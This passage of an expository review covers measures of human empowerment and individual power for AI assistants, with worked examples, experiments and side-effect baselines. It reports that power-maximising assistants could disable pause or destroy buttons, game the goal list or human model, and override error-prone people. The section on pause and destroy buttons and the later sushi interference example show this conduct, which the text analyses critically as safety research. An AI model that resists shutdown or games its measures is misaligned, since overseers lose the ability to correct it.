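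The algorithm introduces no bias, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used it to get essentially exact values for their random worlds. It needs more computation as the table grows. A participant with five moves to choose from at each step has 125 possible sequences over three steps, 3,125 over five, and almost ten million over ten.

The estimate can be wrong if the experimenter fills in the table from too few runs. If the experimenter tries each of the Shuffler's four buttons only once, the buttons will seem to do different things unless all four presses lead to the same room, which has a probability of under 2%. The estimate averages about 1.4 bits, although the true value is 0. Salge and colleagues warn that sparse sampling can greatly overestimate influence in this way. An experimenter can check for the problem by testing an assistant like the Shuffler, for which the true value is known.

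### Sampling when the table is too large

When positions or speeds vary continuously, the experimenter can't list every state. Without noise, empowerment can be infinite, because a person who could set a position with perfect precision could store any amount of information in its decimal places. Rounding the positions makes the problem finite but can make equivalent positions look different. Salge and colleagues describe someone who moves 0.2 units at a time along a line rounded to whole numbers. This person seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, because steps left and right from 1.5 round to 1 and 2, while both steps from 1.0 round to 1.

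*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) extended empowerment to continuous states. Salge and colleagues describe its estimator as keeping the Blahut–Arimoto steps but replacing the sum in d(a) with a Monte Carlo average, which is taken over random samples. The estimator needs a model of the noise, and Jung and colleagues used a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. It also needs many samples for many action sequences, and all of their applications ran offline. According to *Efficient Empowerment* (2015), this kind of calculation takes too much computation for a robot that has to act in real time.

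A faster method treats the later state as a linear function of the actions plus Gaussian noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses it for groups of agents. The actions have a limited total strength, and a standard formula called water-filling divides that strength among the directions in which they can move the state, giving more to directions where noise interferes less. The method is accurate only where small changes in an action produce proportionate changes in the result, which is not the case for a door that is either open or shut.

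In their grid experiments, Du and colleagues simplified further. They ran 1,000 random trajectories from the current state, counted the distinct final arrangements of human and blocks, and took the logarithm. This matches the original definition only in a world without randomness. The Shuffler would score 2 bits, as it did when we counted rooms. Random runs also miss states that are hard to reach. A person choosing randomly among five moves will walk ten squares in a straight line about once in 2.4 million attempts, so 1,000 trajectories will almost certainly miss it. The estimate of influence can therefore be too high in a noisy world and too low over a long horizon.

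Du and colleagues needed an even faster measure for a video game with continuous motion, because their assistant had to learn while people were playing. They ran a few random trajectories from each state (ten in their study of Lunar Lander) and used the variance of the final states in place of empowerment. They took the idea from the state counting in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). They checked this proxy against the known empowerment of a swinging pendulum, and both were highest when the pendulum was upright.

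Variance measures how far apart the results are, which does not always match how many results a person can choose between. If the four rooms are one metre apart along a corridor and the participant presses A, B, C and D equally often, the variance of the final position with the Opener is 1.25. An assistant that sends the participant to A after a press of A or B, and to D after a press of C or D, raises the variance to 2.25 but halves empowerment to 1 bit. The Shuffler has the same variance as the Opener. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy relies on the assumption that noise is the same in every state and small compared with the effect of the actions.

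### Freeing a trapped participant

Du and colleagues tested both the count and the proxy in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human. In one scenario the human stood in the centre with a block on each side, and in the other the human was in a corner behind two blocks. The assistant could push blocks into neighbouring free squares, and it could see the human and the blocks but not the goal. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the human hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

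The main alternative was *goal inference*, in which the assistant assigns a probability to each candidate goal and updates it after each human move. An oracle assistant, which was told the goal, provided an upper limit on performance.

| Assistant | Centre: success | Centre: mean steps | Corner: success | Corner: mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 | 90% | 4.35 |
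| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal among them | 100% | 2.57 | 100% | 4.35 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 | 92% | 4.51 |
| Empowerment, by counting | 100% | 4.8 | 100% | 5.24 |
| Variance proxy | 100% | 6.71 | 99% | 8.79 |
| Told the goal | 100% | 1.91 | 100% | 4.1 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the goal by mistake. The human then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither made progress. An assistant that tried to increase the human's options would have moved the block away. But when the list of goals was short and correct, goal inference succeeded every time and took little more than half as many steps in the centre. The average of 2.27 steps for the long list excludes the half of the trials that failed, so it makes goal inference look better than it was.

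This early experiment shows that an assistant can help someone without knowing their goal, and that a cruder estimate of empowerment makes the help slower. It can't show that the assistant preserved the human's influence better than one that takes over, because no assistant in this grid could take over. The assistants could only move blocks, and the human still had to walk to the goal.

### Learning the estimate from play

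Random trajectories become less informative as the environment grows, because most of them never reach anything interesting. Myers and colleagues instead trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment from records of the human and the assistant acting together. Their method uses *successor representations*, which describe a situation by the states likely to follow it.

One network turns the state, the human's action and the assistant's action into a list of numbers. A second does the same without the human's action, and a third turns a later state into a list of the same length. In training, the networks learn to match each situation with the state that really followed it, and to tell that state apart from those that followed other situations. Once they have learned this, multiplying the first and third lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the logarithm of how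 much more likely the later state is after this action than in general, apart from a constant. The second and third lists give the corresponding figure when the human's action is unknown. Subtracting one from the other leaves

log [ P(later state | state, both actions) / P(later state | state, assistant's action) ] + constant.

The average of the first term is the mutual information between the human's action and the later state, given the current state and the assistant's action. The assistant receives the whole expression as its reward. It cycles through collecting new experience, updating the networks and improving its policy.

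The method needs no table, random trajectories or model of the environment, but each training run took 5 to 10 hours on a graphics processor. The constant in the estimate is harmless in training, because it doesn't change which policy earns the most reward, but it matters in evaluation. If an experimenter trains separate networks for two assistants, their estimates may have different constants, so the experimenter can't report the difference between the estimates as a loss in bits without further calibration. The assistant must also observe the human's actions, and it learns by trial and error with the human present.

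Myers and colleagues repeated the blocked grid test with 2, 5, 7 and 10 blocks. With two blocks, their assistant ended up with rewards similar to those of Du and colleagues' assistant, but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did clearly better, while Du and colleagues' assistant did worse than one that acted at random. A version that considered only the immediate gain in influence performed far worse than one that planned ahead.

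They then moved to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The simulated human had learned by imitating recorded play. The scores are for the cooking task:

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Reward inference | Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
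| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In reward inference, the assistant tried to work out from the human's behaviour what the human was being rewarded for. The random assistant is the more useful comparison, because it beat both established methods in two of the three kitchens and came within a fraction of a point of reward inference in the other. The new method scored 21%, 40% and 32% higher than the random assistant. The 40% gain comes from the kitchen with the lowest scores, where Myers and colleagues averaged only five training runs.

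In one episode, the human started to fill an empty pot, although another pot was nearly full. The trained assistant waited for the human to add an onion and then added one to the same pot. An assistant optimized only for the next dish would presumably have topped up the fuller pot. By adding to the pot the human had chosen, this assistant made the human's choice matter more.

The scores measure task success, so they show that an assistant trained on influence can also be useful. Myers and colleagues did not test real people, who may behave differently from the simulated cook. They also did not include a bystander, whose empowerment can fall while the user's rises.

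### Short and long horizons

The horizon affects empowerment as much as it affects a count. Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for every square of a maze with 100 squares:

| Horizon | Lowest empowerment | Highest empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| 2 steps | 1.58 bits | 3.70 bits |
| 5 steps | 3.46 bits | 5.52 bits |
| 10 steps | 4.50 bits | 6.41 bits |

At ten steps, the worst square gives access to about 23 squares and the best to about 85. At one step, only the adjacent walls matter, and Salge and colleagues point out that someone locked in a small room can then have the same empowerment as someone in an open field. An assistant could lock the door without changing the person's one-step empowerment.

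A very long horizon causes the opposite problem. If the participant has time to reach every square from every other, empowerment is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. An assistant that forced people to take long detours would then leave their measured empowerment unchanged. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because beings who can do everything have no reason to prefer one situation to another. An experimenter who reports empowerment at several horizons can detect both the locked door and the detour.

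### Noise

Unlike the count of reachable rooms, empowerment reflects how reliably the participant's actions determine the outcome. Suppose a fault in the Opener makes each button lead to the right room only 90% of the time, and otherwise to one of the other three at random. The participant can still reach all four rooms, but empowerment falls from 2 bits to 1.37. If the fault gets worse until every press is equally likely to lead to any room, empowerment falls to 0 and the Opener works the same way as the Shuffler.

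An assistant that acts unpredictably adds noise, which lowers the participant's empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, treated unpredictable agents as something an agent motivated by empowerment would avoid. But greater empowerment does not always make participants more likely to get what they need. The participant has 1.585 bits of empowerment with the Idle assistant and none with the Shuffler, but of the two, only the Shuffler ever takes anyone to C. If C is the hospital ward, a participant who needs it may reasonably prefer the Shuffler.

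### Influence that serves no goal

The clock-equipped Carrier from the previous section is as much of a problem for empowerment as it was for the count. The participant fully controls the clock, so empowerment is 2 bits if S′ includes the clock. This Carrier then ties with the Opener and scores higher than the Idle assistant.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues construct a case in which useless influence scores higher on empowerment than the ability to reach goals. A participant has four possible goals, seven switches that nobody needs, and three steps. One assistant lets the switches work but blocks every route to the goals. At each step the participant can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the participant reach any goal with certainty. Only 13 histories are then possible, or 3.70 bits, since the participant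 reaches one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reaches none. An assistant trained to maximise empowerment would therefore keep the switches working and block the goals, and adding more switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

Effective empowerment can correct this mistake. A participant pursuing one of the four goals leaves the switches alone. If the goals are equally likely, the participant has 0 bits of influence with the first assistant and 2 bits with the second, so the second correctly ranks higher. This correction depends on the participant ignoring the switches even when every goal is blocked. A Boltzmann-rational participant in that situation would have no reason to prefer any action, so they would flip switches at random and again make the first assistant look better.

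The experimenter can also leave the switches out of S′ and measure influence only over the things that matter. In the building, recording only the room would bring the clock-equipped Carrier back to 0 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person who cares whether a room is clean, but not where each particle of dust lies. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds such a selection into its definition, on the grounds that an agent need not care about its entire future state. But someone then has to decide what matters to the participant, and empowerment was attractive partly because it seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

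Maximising a person's influence, even over things that matter, can conflict with what the person wants. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer holiday destinations to choose from. An assistant that maximised the family's influence over where they travel would have a reason to discourage them from having a child.

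## Measuring which goals a person could attain

Suppose someone crosses the wires in the Opener's building, so that button A leads to room B, button B to room C, button C to room D and button D to room A. Empowerment is still 2 bits, because each button leads to a different room. Effective empowerment is still 2 bits for the group with mixed goals. But participants who trust the labels never get the room they want.

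Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that measures based only on how well outcomes distinguish one goal from another cannot detect this fault. In their example, a participant has two possible goals, and an interface delivers the one they pursue 90% of the time and otherwise fails. The outcome gives 0.9 bits of information about the goal. If the interface swaps the two goals, the outcome still gives 0.9 bits, although the participant's chance of success drops from 90% to zero.

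An experimenter can detect the swap by asking how likely the participant would be to attain each goal if they pursued it. Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham based a measure on this question in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised version from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They took the idea from welfare economics, where Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, a way of judging people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

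### Capability and individual power

In the 2026 version, a goal g is a set of states, and the *goal-attainment capability* C(s, g) is the discounted probability that a participant in state s who pursued g would attain it:

C(s, g) = 1 if s belongs to g,

C(s, g) = 0 if the episode has ended outside g,

C(s, g) = γ × E[C(s′, g)] in all other cases.

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over chance, the assistant's action and the action of a participant who pursues g. The experimenter works backwards from the final states. The discount γ is slightly below 1, so a goal the participant is certain to attain in three steps has a capability of γ³, or about 0.97 if γ is 0.99. The assistant's policy is the same for every g.

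*Individual power* combines the capabilities for all the goals the participant might have:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ.

A participant who can attain any one of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which makes unreliable options count for less. Two buttons that each lead to a different known room give 1 bit. If each button instead leads to one of two rooms with equal probability, and all four rooms are different, the participant can aim for any of them with a 50% chance of success. With ζ = 2, the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

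Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal. In the building with four buttons, the hall is therefore a goal, which the participant has attained before pressing anything. The next table gives values for ζ = 2, without discounting, when the participant knows how each assistant behaves and makes no mistakes.

| Assistant | Hall | A | B | C | D | Individual power | Power without the hall as a goal |
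|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Opener | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.32 bits | 2 bits |
| Carrier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Shuffler | 1 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | 0.32 bits | −2 bits |

Individual power is the first measure to give the four assistants four different scores. The participant's current goal doesn't affect these scores, because the experimenter calculates the chance of success for every goal in turn. By contrast, when the participant wanted C, the Opener scored below the Idle assistant on entropic choice and effective empowerment.

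The last column follows Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who don't count a goal that the participant has attained before acting, so individual power can be negative. The assistants rank in the same order, but the gaps between them are wider, so an experimenter who reports a loss in bits has to say which convention they used.

The Carrier and the Shuffler score differently because of the exponent ζ. With ζ = 1 and only the rooms as goals, the sum of the capabilities is four times the average task success, and the two assistants tie at 0 bits. With ζ = 2, each of the Shuffler's four chances of ¼ adds only 1/16 to the sum.

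Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that, for goals that no single run can satisfy together, high individual power guarantees a minimum amount of empowerment. For the interface that works 90% of the time, that minimum is 0.53 bits. High empowerment does not guarantee individual power, as their switchboard shows. It gave the participant 9 bits of empowerment but blocked every route to the four goals, so all four capabilities were zero. The measures also differ in less contrived cases, such as the groups of 50 random worlds, where the same world scored highest on both individual power and effective empowerment only 41.8% of the time.

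### Which parts follow from the axioms

Heitzig and Potham begin with six requirements for C:

- It depends only on the probabilities of what happens.
- It is zero exactly when the participant has no chance of attaining the goal.
- It is 1 once they have attained it and less than 1 before, since a goal can become irrelevant while someone waits.
- Before the goal is attained or the episode ends, it depends only on the possible capabilities at the next step and their probabilities.
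- It rises continuously as those capabilities rise.
- If two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, that state doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.

These requirements imply that C = F(E[f(C′)]) before the goal is attained or the episode ends, where C′ is the capability at the next step and f and F are increasing functions, but they don't determine which functions to use. Heitzig and Potham considered adding stricter axioms but decided that it "seems more honest to make a pragmatic choice", and took the simplest functions available. Their f leaves the capability unchanged and F multiplies by γ, which gives the recursion above.

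This choice affects the results. An experimenter could instead average the squares of the capabilities, take the square root and multiply by γ, and all six requirements would still hold. The participant would then have a capability of ½ for each room with the Shuffler, and their individual power would rise from 0.32 bits to 1 bit, the same as with the Carrier. With fourth powers and fourth roots, it would be 1.58 bits with the Shuffler, more than with the Carrier. The axioms for C therefore don't determine which assistant leaves people with less power.

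Seven further requirements determine the formula for I, except for the unit and the exact value of ζ. Four of them imply that individual power is an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal. These four are that the names of the goals don't matter, that power rises continuously with every capability, that a goal equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which situation ranks higher, and that adding an unattainable goal doesn't change power.

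The fifth requirement, a preference for reliability, is that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. The sixth is that delaying everything equally must not change any ranking. Together they imply that each term is C^ζ with ζ above 1, apart from a constant factor. Finally, power over two unrelated worlds must equal the sum of the power over each, which requires the logarithm. A participant with two separate Opener buildings has 25 combined goals and 4.64 bits of power, twice as much as with one building.

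The preference for reliability is the easiest to dispute. If someone has a 40% chance of attaining one goal and a 60% chance of attaining another, changing these to 30% and 70% counts as a gain in power. A person who cared mostly about the first goal would call it a loss. When comparing people, Heitzig and Potham do the opposite and favour whoever has the least power, as a later section explains.

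Heitzig and Potham's main argument for setting ζ to exactly 2 is symmetry. They suggest that an outcome decided entirely by chance should score as far below zero as one decided entirely by the participant scores above it, and only ζ = 2 has this effect. In the last column of the table, the Opener scores 2 bits because the participant decides everything, the Carrier scores 0 bits because nothing varies, and the Shuffler scores −2 bits because chance decides everything. This symmetry isn't evidence about how people weigh a guaranteed option against a risky one.

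### People who make mistakes

Empowerment is a maximum over all the ways a participant could act, so human error can't lower it. Individual power uses a model of what the participant would do for each goal, including their mistakes.

The Boltzmann-rational participant makes fewer mistakes as β rises. With the Opener, they press the right button 90% of the time when β is 3.3, and their individual power is 2.08 bits instead of 2.32. When β is 1, they press the right button only 48% of the time, and their individual power is 0.93 bits, slightly less than the 1 bit they would have with the Carrier. In this building, the Opener scores higher only for participants who press the right button more than half the time. An assistant that maximised individual power would therefore have a reason to stop asking an error-prone person and take them to room A.

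The same model of error limits how many options an assistant should offer. Suppose the assistant shows a menu of k items, each of which leads to a different goal. A Boltzmann-rational participant picks the right item with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1).

Counting only the goals on the menu, individual power is log₂(k × C^ζ). Heitzig and Potham show that it is highest when

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1).

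With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about six items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits | 1 bit |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits | 2.58 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits | 4.32 bits |

Empowerment keeps rising as the menu gets longer, but a participant choosing from 20 items has about as much individual power as one choosing from two. This matches the common experience of being overwhelmed by choice.

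The exact number is of little use to a designer because it depends heavily on β and ζ. The best menu has about two items when β is 1 and about 19 when β is 3. If ζ were 1, no menu would be too long, although the gain from each extra item would shrink towards zero.

The result also depends on the kind of mistake people make. In the Boltzmann model, every extra item makes a mistake more likely, even if it looks nothing like the item the participant wants. If participants instead chose wrongly 10% of the time whatever the length of the menu, individual power would rise without limit as the menu grew. People probably fall between these two cases. A restaurant guest may struggle with 60 unsorted dishes but cope when the menu groups them by course. Before using the measure to judge how many options an assistant offers, an experimenter would need to measure how often people choose wrongly from menus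 of different lengths.

### Asking for confirmation

An assistant can also reduce the effect of mistakes by asking again. In a model by Heitzig and Potham, the participant wants either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The assistant commits in advance to acting only after k matching answers in a row, which means the first command and k − 1 confirmations. If the answers don't match, they start again. Each answer takes one step, and each step multiplies the capability by γ = 0.99. The capability for either goal is

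C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq),

where p = 0.9ᵏ is the probability that all k answers are right, and q = 1 − p − 0.1ᵏ is the probability that they don't match.

| Answers required | Capability for either goal |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.958 |
| 4 | 0.941 |

The assistant does best by asking for the choice and then asking for confirmation once. If it acts on a single answer, it carries out the wrong command 10% of the time. With confirmation, this happens only if the participant makes the same mistake twice. If it asks more than twice, the added delay outweighs the extra safety.

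Two and three answers are so close in value that a small change in the model reverses their ranking. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version did not discount the first round of questions, and the best number was three. A much more patient participant would also get more questions. The 2026 approximation gives four when the discount factor is 0.9999 instead of 0.99.

In this model, mistakes are independent. Someone whose finger slipped will probably notice when the assistant asks again, but someone who misunderstood the question will confirm the wrong answer. Simulating participants with independent errors therefore overstates how well confirmation catches misunderstandings.

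An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask about a command, because empowerment does not account for mistakes. An assistant that maximised individual power over a long period would have an additional reason to ask when the command is irreversible, because the participant still has the choice until the assistant carries it out. A test of such an assistant should therefore record how long participants wait, as well as whether they get what they asked for.

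### Pause and destroy buttons

Confirmation leaves the final decision with the participant, but the same measure can give an assistant a reason to block some decisions. Heitzig and Potham studied a participant who has one button to pause the assistant and another to destroy it permanently. The assistant can disable either button. The participant has y bits of power while the assistant is helping and x bits without its help. Each working button adds 1 bit, because it lets the participant decide one more thing about the world. At each step, the participant pauses the assistant with probability p and destroys it with probability q, if the relevant button works.

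In most of the cases examined, the assistant disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button working. Destruction would permanently end the assistant's help to the participant, and 1 bit rarely makes up for that. A pause is a smaller loss because the participant can undo it.

The assistant disables the pause button if it expects the participant to use it too often. In a numerical example with y = 100, x = 90 and a discount of 0.99, it leaves the button working only if p is below about 1/11. This is roughly because the button adds 1 bit while a pause removes 10, so the expected loss exceeds the gain if pauses occur more than once in ten steps. For p = 5%, the paper's approximation implies that the assistant would allow its own destruction only if q were below about one in a thousand.

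The threshold for pausing depends on y − x, the assistant's estimate of how much its help is worth. An assistant that overestimates its usefulness has more reason to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham list refusal to be paused or destroyed as a possible consequence of their approach, but they doubt that it is clearly undesirable, because the assistant would refuse only when refusing increases measured power. This defence fails if the measurement is wrong, and wrong estimates are one good reason to pause an assistant.

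A participant's high score can also depend on the assistant continuing to work. An Opener that holds the doors open and one that repairs the hinges both give the participant 2.32 bits while they are working. If the Opener stops working, the participant drops to 1.58 bits in the first case but keeps 2.32 in the second. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the model include a small probability of the assistant breaking down at every step. An experimenter can also switch the assistant off partway through a run and recalculate individual power.

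### A key and a locked door

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tried their approach in one small grid. A simulated human's goal was to reach a square behind a locked door, which the human couldn't open. The assistant could pick up a key and unlock the door. The assistant was not given the goal, and every open square counted as a possible goal.

The assistant first learned how the human would behave for each possible goal. It then learned its own policy together with the human's chance of attaining each goal under that policy. During this second phase, it received more reward when the human had more power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped aside so the human could pass.

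The most interesting result is that the assistant stepped aside, because the human would have remained stuck if it had stood in the doorway. But the experiment had only one human and one layout, and it included no assistant trained on a competing measure. Franzmeyer and colleagues had already trained an assistant to open a door by rewarding it for the participant's choice. A test that separates the measures would need an environment where they reward different actions, such as one with a long menu or a panel of useless switches.

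The calculation becomes harder in larger environments because it requires predicting the human's behaviour for every goal. Heitzig and Potham suggest learning from random samples of goals, but they don't know whether the second phase of their algorithm would reliably converge. In the 2026 paper, they leave scalable estimation and empirical validation to a companion paper. Their evidence so far consists of proofs, small models worked out by hand, and the five runs in the grid.

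Records of actual use can't replace this calculation, since each person pursues only one goal at a time. They can support a weaker statement. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use P, the share of runs in which people attain the goal they pursued, and Q, the share that would satisfy a goal picked at random. If every goal is equally common, the outcomes reveal at least

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

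bits about people's goals. For participants who want the four rooms equally often, this gives 2 bits with the Opener, 0.60 with the Idle assistant, and 0 with the Carrier and the Shuffler. With the crossed wires it still gives 0.42 bits, because never getting the right room is also informative. The experimenter therefore has to check that P is greater than Q before treating the figure as good news. They also need to know what each person was trying to do, which is easy in a simulation and often hard elsewhere. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the figure for monitoring, and warn that an assistant rewarded for it would corrupt it.

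### Who chooses the goals

Calculating individual power requires a list of possible goals, and the choice of list can change the ranking. For example, the clock-equipped Carrier takes everyone to room A but lets them set the time. If the goals are the hall and the four rooms, it scores 1 bit, like the ordinary Carrier. If every combination of room and clock reading is a goal, it scores 2.32 bits and ties with the Opener.

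The same thing happens with more sensible goals. Suppose room A contains 12 desks, and the experimenter lists each desk as a separate goal but lists rooms B, C and D as one goal each. An assistant that can open either room A or all three other rooms will open room A, because that makes 12 goals attainable instead of three. All goals count equally in the sum, so splitting one into finer versions gives it more weight. Heitzig and Potham recognise that people could distort a set of goals in this way, by mistake or on purpose.

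One alternative they discuss is to make every state of the model a goal. This removes the need to choose a list of goals, but someone still has to choose the states, and clock readings would count as goals again if the modeller included the clock. They also suggest taking the goals from what language models have learned about human goals in general. This would avoid collecting data on each individual, but it would give unusual goals less protection if they rarely appeared in the language model's training data.

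Equal weights also mean that a goal almost nobody has counts as much as one that many people would give up everything else for. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the assistant gradually learns which goals are likely and weights the sum accordingly. This would bring the measure closer to ordinary assistance but give less protection to people who change their minds.

An assistant that has any influence over the list of goals can raise its score without helping anyone. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, an assistant that maximises this kind of measure can game the choice of goals, a problem they leave to a separate manuscript. Heitzig and Potham raise a similar worry, which they call "wishful thinking", about the model of the human. With the Opener, changing the model's β from 1 to 3.3 raises individual power from 0.93 to 2.08 bits, even if the actual participant still presses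 the wrong button half the time. The experimenter should therefore fix the list of goals and the model of the human before a test, without using anything the assistant has learned.

### Options the participant doesn't know about

If an assistant hands someone a remote control with a thousand unlabeled buttons, each of which would change the world in a different way, the person's empowerment is almost 10 bits. Individual power is also almost 10 bits if the experimenter assumes that the person knows what the buttons do. If the person has to press at random, each of the thousand goals has a capability of 1/1,000, and individual power is almost −10 bits. Adding buttons raises empowerment but lowers the individual power of a person who presses at random.

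Heitzig and Potham analysed a smaller version in the 2025 paper. An assistant can do either of two tasks, A or B. It can carry out one task immediately, commit to a meaning for each of two buttons, or offer two buttons without saying what they do. With ζ = 2 and the two tasks as the only goals, the results are as follows:

| What the assistant does | Individual power |
|---|---|
| Carries out A immediately | 0 bits |
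| Commits to what each button does, and the participant makes no mistakes | 1 bit |
| Offers unexplained buttons and responds to the press | −1 bit |

Under this measure, choosing blindly is worse than having no choice. An assistant that maximises individual power therefore has a reason to explain the buttons and keep its promises. But explaining the buttons scores higher than carrying out A immediately only if the participant presses the right one more than about 71% of the time. If the participant is less accurate than that, the assistant would again score higher by deciding for them.

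The model also includes what participants believe about the assistant. In the 2025 version, the participant expects the worst action that the assistant has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham admit this is unrealistic but chose it to give the assistant a reason to make commitments. In both versions, the assistant may have a reason to give people false beliefs about one another, as discussed later.

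Ignorance can also remove an option completely. If room C has a second entrance that the participant doesn't know about, a realistic model gives them no chance of using it, and their capability for C may be zero. Telling them about the entrance then raises their individual power as much as unlocking a door would. An experimenter who assumes the participant knows the whole building would find no difference between an assistant that mentions the entrance and one that doesn't.

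Real people can also learn by trying things. If the buttons in the hall had no labels but participants could come back and try again, anyone who wanted C would find it within four presses. Without discounting, they would have as much power as with labelled buttons. Trying things doesn't help when the first press ends the episode, or when one of the thousand buttons does something irreversible. To measure the power of people who are still learning, the experimenter has to include what they have learned so far in the state and use a horizon long enough for them to explore.

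## The comparison that decides what counts as a restriction

A participant has 0 bits of empowerment with the Carrier. To say that the Carrier *restricts* them, an experimenter needs a second course of events in which they would have had more. The *reference policy* is the assistant behaviour that produces this second course. *Disempowerment* is the participant's empowerment under the reference policy minus their empowerment with the tested assistant. In the building with four buttons, the answer depends heavily on the reference:

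| Tested assistant | Empowerment | Loss against Idle | Loss against Opener | Loss against Shuffler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.585 bits | 0 | 0.415 | −1.585 |
| Opener | 2 bits | −0.415 | 0 | −2 |
| Carrier | 0 bits | 1.585 | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffler | 0 bits | 1.585 | 2 | 0 |

The Carrier restricts the participant by 1.585 bits compared with Idle, but by nothing compared with the Shuffler. The Idle assistant never touches a door, yet it counts as a restriction of 0.415 bits compared with the Opener.

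Three common references are an assistant that does nothing (Idle), one that acts at random (the Shuffler), and the best one available (the Opener). An experimenter can also compare the current state with the starting state, or with what would happen if the assistant did nothing from the current step on.

### From a hidden score to a baseline

Most of what researchers know about these comparisons comes from work on *side effects*, which are changes an agent makes to the world that its task doesn't require. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small grids to test for these and other safety problems. In one grid, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back.

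The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step. A second score, hidden from the agent, also subtracts 5 points for a box left against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses this grid, the short route gets 45 visible points and 35 hidden points, while the long route gets 43 of each. The two learning agents that Leike and colleagues tried did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden scores, as expected, because they were not designed to handle side effects. Researchers now also give these grids to language models as text. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the model the grid, its own identity in it and the available actions, but does not describe the goals or dangers.

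The hidden score needs no reference policy, because the designers decided in advance that a box in a corner is bad. But Leike and colleagues point out that each hidden score fits one grid and need not carry over to another. A more general method subtracts a penalty from the task reward r:

r − β × d(sₜ; s′ₜ).

Here sₜ is the actual state, s′ₜ is the *baseline* state the experimenter compares it to, d is a measure of the difference, and β is the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the baseline and the measure as separate choices and tested the combinations.

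The simplest d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It fails on the box. Even when the agent pushes the box to the right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can never restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the largest possible penalty, and the agent takes the short one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* instead:

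d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

The measure is the average fall, over all |S| states of the world, in how easily the agent can reach each state. R(x; s), the ease of reaching s from x, is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs by the best route. A box in a corner puts many more states out of reach than a box on the right, and agents with this penalty took the longer route.

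### Where the two courses of events separate

Suppose a participant uses the building with four buttons every day. On Monday the assistant jams door A, and it does nothing after that. On Wednesday the owner closes door B for repairs. The participant's empowerment is 1 bit on Monday and Tuesday and 0 on Wednesday. How much of this the assistant took away depends on the baseline:

| Compared with | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
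|---|---|---|---|
| The building as it was at the start | 0.585 bits | 0.585 bits | 1.585 bits |
| An assistant that had done nothing since the start | 0.585 bits | 0.585 bits | 1 bit |
| An assistant that does nothing from that morning on | 0.585 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The *starting-state* baseline counts options lost through the owner's own decision against the assistant. If the assistant is penalised for that loss, it has a reason to stop the owner. Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour, which they call *interference*, in a simulated sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent can reach its own goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With the starting state as baseline, agents trained on relative reachability took the dish away, because once someone has eaten the sushi, every state that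 contains it is out of reach.

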